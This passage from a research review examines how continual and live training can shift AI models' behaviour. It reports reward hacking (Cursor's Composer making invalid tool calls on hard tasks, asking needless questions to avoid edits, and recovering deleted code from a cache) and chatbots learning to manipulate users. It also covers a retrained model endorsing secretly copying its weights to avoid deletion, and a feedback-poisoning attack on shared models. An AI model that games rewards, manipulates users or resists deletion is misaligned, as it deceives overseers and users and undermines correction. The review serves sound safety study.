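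The main test used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and three simulated users who worked on school maths problems. A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, and asked for revisions whenever a reply contained bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None mentioned these preferences in their opening messages, so a suitable first reply showed that the agent had retained something from earlier sessions. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the agent needed to give a suitable first reply three sessions in a row. For comparison, they tested Mem0, a memory system that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

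| Simulated user | Weights shared by all three users | Separate weights for each user | Mem0, separate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

Sharing the weights sped up learning for all three users. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the three preferences are related, but the shared model also learned from all three users' conversations, which may explain much of the gain.

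Subramani and colleagues, in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, cite the student as an example of a learning agent deployed with poor incentives. The example is fair because the agent's reward depended on helping someone hide the use of AI. (With shared weights, the same model also graded the homework.) But the reward concerned only formatting, and a student who disliked bold text would have produced the same training signal. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the agent adapted and did not test whether it became more willing to deceive people in other work. The experiment does show that a small model can absorb an unstated preference into its weights in fewer than 20 sessions, without anyone first reviewing what it will learn.

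### Users who steer a shared model on purpose

When many people share one set of weights, one of them may try to change the answers everyone else gets. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether an ordinary user could do this with only prompts and votes. They mixed simulated feedback from such an attacker with normal user feedback and trained small open models on the result. On multiple-choice questions about invented entities, the rate of false answers rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

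In these experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not on their share of the total. One hundred of them still had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback seldom concerns the attacker's subject, so it does little to cancel the change.

The attack had less effect when the model wrote its own answers. For invented entities and false news, the model usually reverted to what it knew before. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. A bias towards insecure code carried over much more, appearing in 60% of solutions when a tenth of 2,000 ratings were malicious. Hillel and colleagues infer that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new falsehood. If so, an agent's tendencies may be easier to steer than its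 beliefs, though a bias in how it writes one kind of code is much narrower than a new objective.

### Are simulated users too easy to exploit?

Most of this evidence depends on language models that imitate people imperfectly. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how well agents performed with real Americans on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports that simulators have difficulty reproducing the variety of real users, so assistants trained on them do poorly with unusual people.

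Errors in simulating users might also make manipulation look harder than it is. According to *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), simulated people often behaved more carefully than real ones, so they might be harder to exploit. Real users disclosed more personal information when they had explicit control over it, while some simulations showed the opposite.

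Williams and colleagues chose how exploitable their simulated users would be, so their results don't show how many real people reward harmful encouragement. They reply that their argument needs only a small minority, and some people almost certainly do give a thumbs-up to bad advice. That answers the objection about numbers, but the simulated users also reacted to every conversation according to a script, whereas real people rate few replies and often for unrelated reasons. Noisy ratings would slow the learning, and a very small minority might have no noticeable effect before the developer changed the model for other reasons.

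*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes real users who recognised a chatbot's flattery and stopped conversing with it, using it only for practical tasks. Simulated users who never leave can't show this response. The drop in use would lower the reward of an agent that learned from how much people used it. An agent that learned only from ratings would just stop getting ratings from the users who objected to the flattery, as in the example of users who leave.

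Some direct evidence comes from people. Williams and colleagues point to a study in which training on human ratings led models to mislead annotators about whether answers were correct. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn the "love" reactions that users give to messages. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to say goodbye. Messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and to 2.8% with aggressive training, and the aggressively trained model sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. This is the same mechanism with a far milder result. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o is a more serious case from a real product.

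Some developers actually train on simulated users, so the objection matters less for them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains against a frozen model that predicts how users will engage. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user's changing emotions serve as the reward for an empathetic chatbot, and different simulated users produce different results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that in conversations with simulated users, a model's reward kept rising after an outside measure of quality had begun to fall. The model had learned tricks such as piling up questions. Penalties for these tricks, revised as new tricks appeared, kept the outside measure high.

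Simulations provide strong evidence that training small models on exploitable feedback can lead them to cause targeted harm, but only weak evidence about how often or how fast this would happen with the public.

### A new objective or a conditional habit?

The changes in Williams and colleagues' chatbot are lasting and unintended, so whether they amount to objective drift depends on the chatbot's current objective. That objective might be to win approval, in which case the chatbot encourages drug use only because certain users approve of it. Or the chatbot might have learned a narrower rule, such as "agree with people who seem dependent".

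The normal benchmark scores and the sound advice to most users fit either account, since both policies earn approval. The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics within a setting, and often to other settings, which is more than we would expect from a narrow rule. The researchers' online summary, *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, says the models "seem to internalize the bad behavior". The booking results look like the strongest sign of an aim, because the chatbot gained approval another way once screening had blocked the first. But the optimiser produced that change during a new round of training, so the chatbot may only have acquired a different habit.

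The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question, because it may not reflect what actually produces the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues let a chatbot from the therapy setting reason privately before it replied, it almost always justified encouragement by appealing to the user's own good, even if it had to misread the situation to do so. They call this motivated reasoning.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) follows up on this with reinforcement learning in several other tasks. After training, the models were given written principles that opposed what they had learned, and the further training had gone, the more they argued that violating those principles was justified. Explicit instructions failed to restore the old behaviour, which counts against the idea that the models had only changed their beliefs about what people wanted. This doesn't establish that their objectives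 changed, because a stubborn habit would also explain the result.

A better test would separate approval from the cues that usually predict it. The experimenter could script users who seem dependent on the chatbot but have said that they value being contradicted. A chatbot with a habit of encouraging dependent people would still encourage them, while one that favours approval would be candid. The experimenter could then offer a way to gain approval that never appeared in training, such as letting the chatbot choose which users receive a rating form. If it consistently chose satisfied users while its weights were frozen, a narrow habit would no longer plausibly explain its behaviour.

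## What has happened in products trained on live use?

A company that trains on interactions with real customers doesn't have to simulate them, and it can learn from far more interactions than a laboratory experiment can. But it is trying to improve its product, so it often changes several things at once. Outsiders also learn only what it chooses to publish. The most detailed published accounts of live training come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models.

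### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

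0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's training method needs examples from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the net reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected. The reward was designed to achieve this.

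### How Composer learns from its users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands to complete whole tasks. Most of its training happens before release, in simulated sessions that Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as close copies of real ones. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, explains that live training can only refine a model that is already good, because people would not use a bad one and it would get no feedback.

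Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe the live stage:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
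5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. Jackson and colleagues do not publish the full reward, but they do report an A/B test on Composer 1.5 in which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error.

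CursorBench consists of tasks from the company's own engineers, with short, often vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines of code. It covers code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts, so it should show whether Composer still does its job well. It may be less useful for detecting slow drift, because the tests' stated purpose is to check that a checkpoint is no worse than the previous one. In the flattery model from earlier sections, flattery eventually passes 90% but never rises by more than about 0.3 percentage points in a single update, so only a comparison with a much older checkpoint would reveal the change.

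A model may also behave differently with users than it does in tests. Cassano says that during simulated training the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

### Two reward hacks

During live training, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Tool calls are the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making one.

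A small calculation shows how this can happen without any planning by the model. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and training subtracts no baseline. On each task, the model makes a broken call with probability *p* and otherwise makes a real attempt. Broken calls are discarded, so they have no effect on the update. If attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time, they earn −0.4 on average, so training makes them less likely. The logit of *p* therefore rises by 0.4*p*(1 − *p*) per update, eight times as fast as in the flattery model, and broken calls go from 1% to 50% in about 270 updates. On an easy task with an 80% success rate, attempts earn 0.6 and broken calls become rarer. The model therefore learns to make broken calls specifically on hard tasks, provided that it can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

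Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the calculation, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.4 for trying, so the model would learn to make fewer broken calls. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found this hack.

Composer also learned to postpone risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor deliberately gave Tab's reward a similar feature, so Tab receives no penalty for staying silent. But Tab's silence barely affects a programmer, whereas an unnecessary question from an agent delays work the user has asked for. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not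 intervened. The company caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes hacks harder to get away with than on a benchmark, because real users complain. Simulated training also produces hacks. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model was supposed to rebuild deleted features of a program, but in one case it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this through automated monitoring rather than user complaints.

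Users can complain only about problems they notice. Missing edits are easy to see, but if Composer had learned to leave failed tests out of its summaries, users might have sent fewer dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition they state themselves.

Neither hack is good evidence of objective drift. Each exploited a different flaw in the reward, so the model may have learned two separate habits. A general tendency to avoid attempts that might fail would explain the hacks equally well. Cursor could have distinguished these explanations by testing a saved checkpoint on tasks where neither hack was possible, to see whether the model avoided difficult work in some other way.

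### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's best-known problem with user feedback arose in a batch update, completed on 25 April 2025, that replaced one frozen version of GPT-4o with another. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

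Changing how rewards are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose flattery lowers the primary score by 0.04 and raises user approval by 0.05. If the primary score has 90% of the weight, flattery loses 0.031 overall and training makes it rarer. With equal weights, it gains 0.005 and training makes it more common. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with one change removed, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

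The tests before release mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to exposing a model that had become too good at earning high ratings. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive user signals, and later called that decision wrong.

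By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch. The recovery was simple partly because there was an obvious version to restore. A product that released a checkpoint every five hours would have released about 19 in four days, and if the change had been gradual, its developers would have had to work out how far back to go.

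### The spread of the goblins

The goblin habit mentioned in the first section also came from batch training, but without any reward from users. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and OpenAI used a special reward to train the one called "Nerdy". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how this reward affected several generations of models.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led OpenAI to investigate. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with these words higher.

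During training, goblin mentions also rose in responses without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in responses with it. A change in one tendency shared by all personalities would produce this pattern. For example, tripling the odds of a mention would raise a rate of 1% to about 3% and a rate of 0.01% to about 0.03%. The second increase is so small that a check of ordinary responses could easily miss it.

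OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Some of the model's outputs containing the rewarded words became examples for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It used these words even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Deleting the older models' weights would not have prevented this, because the new model could learn the habit from the data.

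OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these words.

These two cases are good evidence that feedback can change a model's propensity well beyond what developers intended, and the goblin case also shows that the change can spread from one context to another. They are much weaker evidence about how a model behaves when each update affects the next day's training data, because OpenAI chose the data and could stop between versions.

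### Products in late 2026

It is unclear whether Cursor still trains on live use. SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026, and Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Cursor's May announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training on constructed tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), published in August, describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for a model that was also available in Cursor. Neither mentions live training, but this is weak evidence that it stopped, since a product announcement can easily leave out a final stage of refinement.

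Other companies now sell tools for similar training. The startup Trajectory connects open models to a customer's product and retrains them on feedback about the models' work. According to MediaPost, around its launch in May 2026 Trajectory retrained models weekly and aimed to update them hourly or after every interaction. By early November it had opened its platform to the public, and Inc. Russia listed the legal AI company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among its customers. Trajectory's founders say people keep control of the training. In November, Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announced a public preview of tools for retraining open models, including on records of what a company's agents have done.

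Google's "sleep" method moves what a model has learned in use into its long-term weights. It was still research when Google published a post about it on 27 October. According to Search Engine Journal, the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set.

Meta used repeated batch training on a very large scale to develop a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of the model, refined with data that included real user traffic. Seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement over the baseline in seven-day A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. Over the project, instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. Longer conversations could mean that users enjoyed the model more or that some had become dependent on it, and a week is a short time to distinguish between these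 explanations.

| System | Source of feedback | Pace of updates | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | September 2025 |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to the agent | As often as every five hours | March 2026 |
| Trajectory's customers | Feedback from each product | Weekly | May 2026 |
| Meta's chat models | Internal and real user traffic | 15 generations, with deployments from July 2024 to April 2025 | March 2026 |

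### What a drift study would need from these companies

A/B tests provide a control group, but usually only for a short time. To measure drift, a company would have to keep serving one old checkpoint to a random group of users for months while the main version continued to learn. Both groups would get the same changes to the editor, tools and instructions. Any lasting difference between the models would then be due to the continued learning, including the effects of any fixes engineers made to the reward along the way.

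Comparing separate groups does not work well when the learner's decisions affect everyone. Lyft had this problem with its system for matching drivers to riders, which has used online reinforcement learning since 2021. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between two systems over successive periods. The published benefits include over $30 million in extra annual revenue and faster pickups. A drift study that alternated versions would need care, because users might carry habits from one period into the next.

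Outside researchers would also need checkpoints, the model's weights saved at successive points in training. Cursor has published charts and summary figures for Composer's live training, but not these weights. Storage need not be an obstacle. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, says that a full copy of the weights takes about one terabyte, and that the changes after one training step might take a twentieth of that. If live updates compressed equally well, a year of checkpoints at five-hour intervals would fit in about 90 terabytes.

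The largest gap is in what companies measure. Acceptance, engagement and surviving edits show whether people use the product, but not whether a coding agent has become less willing to report its own failures. The published cases are also only those that a company noticed and chose to describe, so they cannot show how often such changes occur.

Researchers can build a small version of the same loop with open software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) imitates Tab's training with a public model of 1.5 billion parameters and an editor plugin that can report whether a user accepts each suggestion. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had another language model score the suggestions. The average score rose from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 6.9 after. The team measured only code quality, but it could also have used the original model as a frozen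 control to test other behaviour.

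## What do repeated fine-tuning and self-training do to a model's values?

Researchers who train open models can save any number of checkpoints and run any test on them, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial product. Most have measured how often each checkpoint refuses harmful requests. A fall in refusals might mean that the model's objective has changed, or only that training has weakened its refusals without changing its other choices. To tell which, researchers need tests where the model chooses between options and there is nothing to refuse, but few studies include them.

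### Models that set their own training tasks

Shao and colleagues, who ran some of the experiments on notes and memories described earlier, also tested models that had retrained their own weights. Four of these models had used a method called Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and then tries to solve them. The model gets more reward for inventing problems it can learn from, and it also gets reward for correct answers. A Python program checks the problems and the answers, and the method uses no outside data.

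The starting models were 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, including two "Coder" versions specialised in programming. Three benchmarks measured how often the models replied safely to harmful requests. A fourth, RedCode-Gen, measured how often the Coder models refused to write malicious programs.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
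| Base 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell. Some of the drops are weak evidence by themselves. For example, the drop from 64.0% to 59.5% on HarmBench is a net change of 18 requests out of 400. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so its drops of 6 to 9 points cannot be due to chance.

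The Coder models' scores dropped far more on malicious code than on any other benchmark. The smaller model refused 50 of 160 requests before self-training and only one afterwards. Its training had rewarded it for solving programming problems and never for declining one, so it may have learned to answer anything that looked like a programming task. That would be a loss of refusals in one area rather than a general preference for harm, which should have caused a much larger drop on the other benchmarks.

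These models also had little safety training to lose. The two base models had learned to predict text but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they gave unsafe replies to more than a third of the HarmBench requests at the start. Some of their "safe" replies may have been muddled, in which case clearer answers after training would count as a loss of safety. A fifth model, AgentGen, is a useful check because it started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training. It trained on planning tasks in environments generated by a language model, and its score on 2,000 agent safety tests also fell.

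Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero on two of the 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, so the trend would be easier to extrapolate than the abrupt change in their customer-service agent.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, trains on tasks built around its own recent failures. Shao and colleagues tested it on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, and counted how often it completed the unsafe action:

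| Type of risk | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Operating system | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Phishing emails | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Web | 54.5% | 68.2% |
| Code | 68.2% | 77.3% |
| Office software | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Accounts | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Social media | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| All | 39.5% | 55.3% |

An agent that gets better at using a computer will also complete harmful tasks more often. A separate measure of whether the agent intended the unsafe action also rose in most categories, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. In one test, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the retrained one opened an image editor and completed the task.

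Shao and colleagues describe this as both forgetting and an obsession with carrying out tasks. Such an obsession would be a changed objective, but RiOSWorld cannot establish it because all its cases concern safety risks. A better test would give the agent harmless tasks that it ought to abandon, for example because the user mentions halfway through that the work is no longer needed.

### Retraining on a model's own replies

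Absolute-Zero rewards correct answers, but self-training without any reward or selection should have much less effect. Suppose a model trains to imitate all of its own replies. The average update is the sum, over every possible reply *y*, of *p*(*y*) times the gradient of log *p*(*y*). Each term equals the gradient of *p*(*y*), and because the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0. This training therefore doesn't push the model in any particular direction, although chance can still move it.

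*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) follows personality traits through repeated cycles of this kind. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept training on documents it had produced, with its weights carried over from cycle to cycle, none of the traits grew. Some traits did grow under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. With weights carried over, a trait called "bliss" grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and general misalignment hardly grew.

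DPO can amplify a trait that nobody rewards if the preferred replies come from the latest model and the rejected ones from an earlier version. Say the latest model shows the trait in 20% of its replies and the earlier one in 10%. If replies are paired at random, the trait appears only in the preferred reply in 18% of pairs (0.2 × 0.9) and only in the rejected reply in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). Training on these pairs strengthens the trait, and the next cycle can begin with another gap between the new model and an older one.

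The growth in misanthropy is closer to a change in values than anything in the Absolute-Zero results, because misanthropy isn't a failure to refuse. It would count as objective drift only if it also affected the model's choices across different kinds of task. The contrast between the two training methods also suggests that self-training isn't dangerous in itself, and that much of the risk depends on how developers select and compare the model's outputs.

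### Fifteen kinds of behaviour

Refusals are only a small part of what developers try to instil. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tracked 15 dimensions of behaviour, including truthfulness, sycophancy, bias, instruction following, and attitudes to power and shutdown. They adapted four alignment-trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to mathematics or programming. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate reference solutions, or reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program scores them.

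Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53. Elcock and colleagues then checked each of the 60 combinations of model and measure for a change of more than 5 points. After supervised fine-tuning, 18 had clearly shifted, 32 were statistically equivalent to the original, and 10 were uncertain. After reinforcement learning, 3 had clearly shifted, 47 were equivalent, and 10 were uncertain.

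Part of the reason is probably the text each method trains on. Imitation raises the probability of every word in somebody else's solution, including words irrelevant to getting the answer right. Reinforcement learning mostly reweights solutions the model already produces. In the version used here, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the update favors none of them.

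The two methods also differed in their training settings. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high for mathematics and twice as high for programming, and it took about twice as many steps. Reinforcement learning included a small KL penalty for diverging from the original model. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination only once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two training setups have different effects, but weaker evidence that imitation itself is the cause. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safe when the reward comes from user approval.

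Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning helped, but only a strong penalty made much difference. For two of the models, Elcock and colleagues examined 112 more detailed measures at several strengths:

| Strength of penalty (β) | Average shift, in percentage points | Measures clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average shift. It applies to movement in any direction, so it also reversed some improvements.

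Elcock and colleagues also examined how the models represented seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking. For each concept, they fed in contrasting examples, recorded the network's internal activity, and measured the distance between the averages for the two sides. After supervised fine-tuning, some of these distances had shrunk, especially for refusal and power-seeking, which means that the network separated the two sides less sharply. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the distances. The size of a concept's change correlated with the change in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95.

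The internal measurements also detected change that the behavioural scores missed. In one training run, sycophancy changed early and then partly recovered, but the internal distance from the original model kept growing. A return to normal scores therefore does not prove that the model has returned to its earlier state. The internal measurements would need careful calibration before use as an alarm, because the correlation was negative for some concepts, including power-seeking.

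Forgetting to refuse harmful requests can't explain all of these results, because several of the tests asked about preferences and contained no harmful request. Training on unrelated work seems to have disturbed several tendencies at once rather than given the models a common new objective. Of the 60 changes under supervised fine-tuning, 28 went in one direction, 30 went in the other, and two were exactly neutral. The pattern also varied between models. The questions about power and shutdown were multiple-choice, which is a poor substitute for watching an agent that could actually gain power or avoid being shut down.

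### Trained habits under new rewards

*Alignment Tipping Process* makes the broader claim that alignment training does not last once an agent learns from experience. The maths experiment by Han and colleagues, described earlier, kept the weights fixed while the agents gathered experience. It is still relevant here because the researchers had first trained some of the agents to use the coding tool.

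That training initially improved accuracy. A version trained with DPO solved 62.4% of hard problems, against 54.8% for the original model. The benefit disappeared when the prompt included five easy problems and their past rewards. The DPO version's accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the original model's 50.3% with the same history, and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored lower still.

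Another experiment by Han and colleagues points the other way. Eight agents negotiated over a number, some told to push it up and the rest to push it down, and a violation was counted if an agent's proposal didn't move in its assigned direction. Over six rounds, violations became more common among untrained Qwen3 agents and among GPT-4.1-mini agents. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles consistently had few violations. Alignment training can therefore hold up under social pressure, at least for a few rounds. The weights were fixed in both experiments, so neither shows that a model's objective changed or that it forgot a refusal it had learned.

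### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change more than refusals comes from a single round of training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code and found misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect now called emergent misalignment. A loss of refusals would explain why a model complies with harmful requests, but not why it starts misbehaving in response to harmless ones. However, Shao and colleagues point out that the insecure examples were chosen deliberately, whereas a self-training agent finds its own material.

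Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, has a leading explanation for why the damage spreads, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. He thinks fine-tuning sometimes changes the character the model plays. A model trained to write insecure code may start to act like the sort of character who would write it, and such a character also behaves badly in other situations. Evans also thinks stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones.

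Emergent misalignment may change what a model represents as true, as well as how it speaks. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true (1) or false (0). In Llama 3.3 70B, emergent misalignment raised the probe's score for certain falsehoods by 0.44. The same amount of training to speak as the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace raised the score for beliefs of her era by at most 0.17, and in Qwen3 8B that score fell slightly. The comparison is suggestive but not exact, because the two kinds of training were tested on different statements.

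Training can apparently spread good conduct broadly as well as bad. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits, their scores improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

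### New facts

A learning agent will also pick up new facts, which can change what it does without changing what it values. Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, taught Qwen3-32B fictional news from 2027 that a prestigious research consortium had concluded that certain advanced AI models were moral persons. The training set contained 6,903 invented documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and training made three passes over them.

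Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI that had taken bitcoin from its user as payment for degrading work. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. The original model sided with the AI even more often when Juggins put the news in its prompt. This suggests training had changed the model's beliefs more than its values, by the first section's check for new knowledge.

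In longer tests, another model ran the retrained model through seven scenarios, five times each, with mixed results. In an interview about AI welfare, the retrained model argued that it was itself a moral person, although the fictional report covered only 11 other models. In one run, it also endorsed secretly copying its weights to another server to avoid deletion, but it rejected disabling a shutdown mechanism. In five workplace scenarios, including ones about shutdown and blackmail, it behaved much like the original model. In the last scenario, it tended to invent tool calls, which obscured any other effect. Its behavior changed almost only when the subject was AI welfare, and that change is too narrow to count as a new objective. Juggins did not test the prompted model in these scenarios, so belief is a less certain explanation for these results.

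Facts that contradict what a model already knows may be riskier. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) finds that training a model on false facts can make it misaligned, even when the facts are realistic. The researchers selected 12 news events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event, they wrote one dataset with the true outcome and two with the same false one. One false dataset contained instructions to give the false answer and never admit it was false, while the other described a coherent alternative world in which the answer was true.

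This matters for continual learning because facts change. If a model learned that one person holds an office and someone else has since taken over, the correct update contradicts what it learned, just as a falsehood would. Routine updates could therefore have some of the same side effects, though an agent that also receives the surrounding news has more reason to accept the change than one told to deny what it learned.

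### One task after another

A deployed agent would go through many rounds of training, on different subjects and in an unplanned order. Normally a developer decides when a round begins, but the security company Irregular reported in September 2026 that agents had retrained their own models during maintenance work.

Even within one task, the length of training matters. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through a training dataset containing harmful examples. Training on mathematics and code caused a similar but milder rise. Four existing defences slowed the loss of safety considerably, but none stopped it, so a defence that looks good after a short test may only have postponed the problem.

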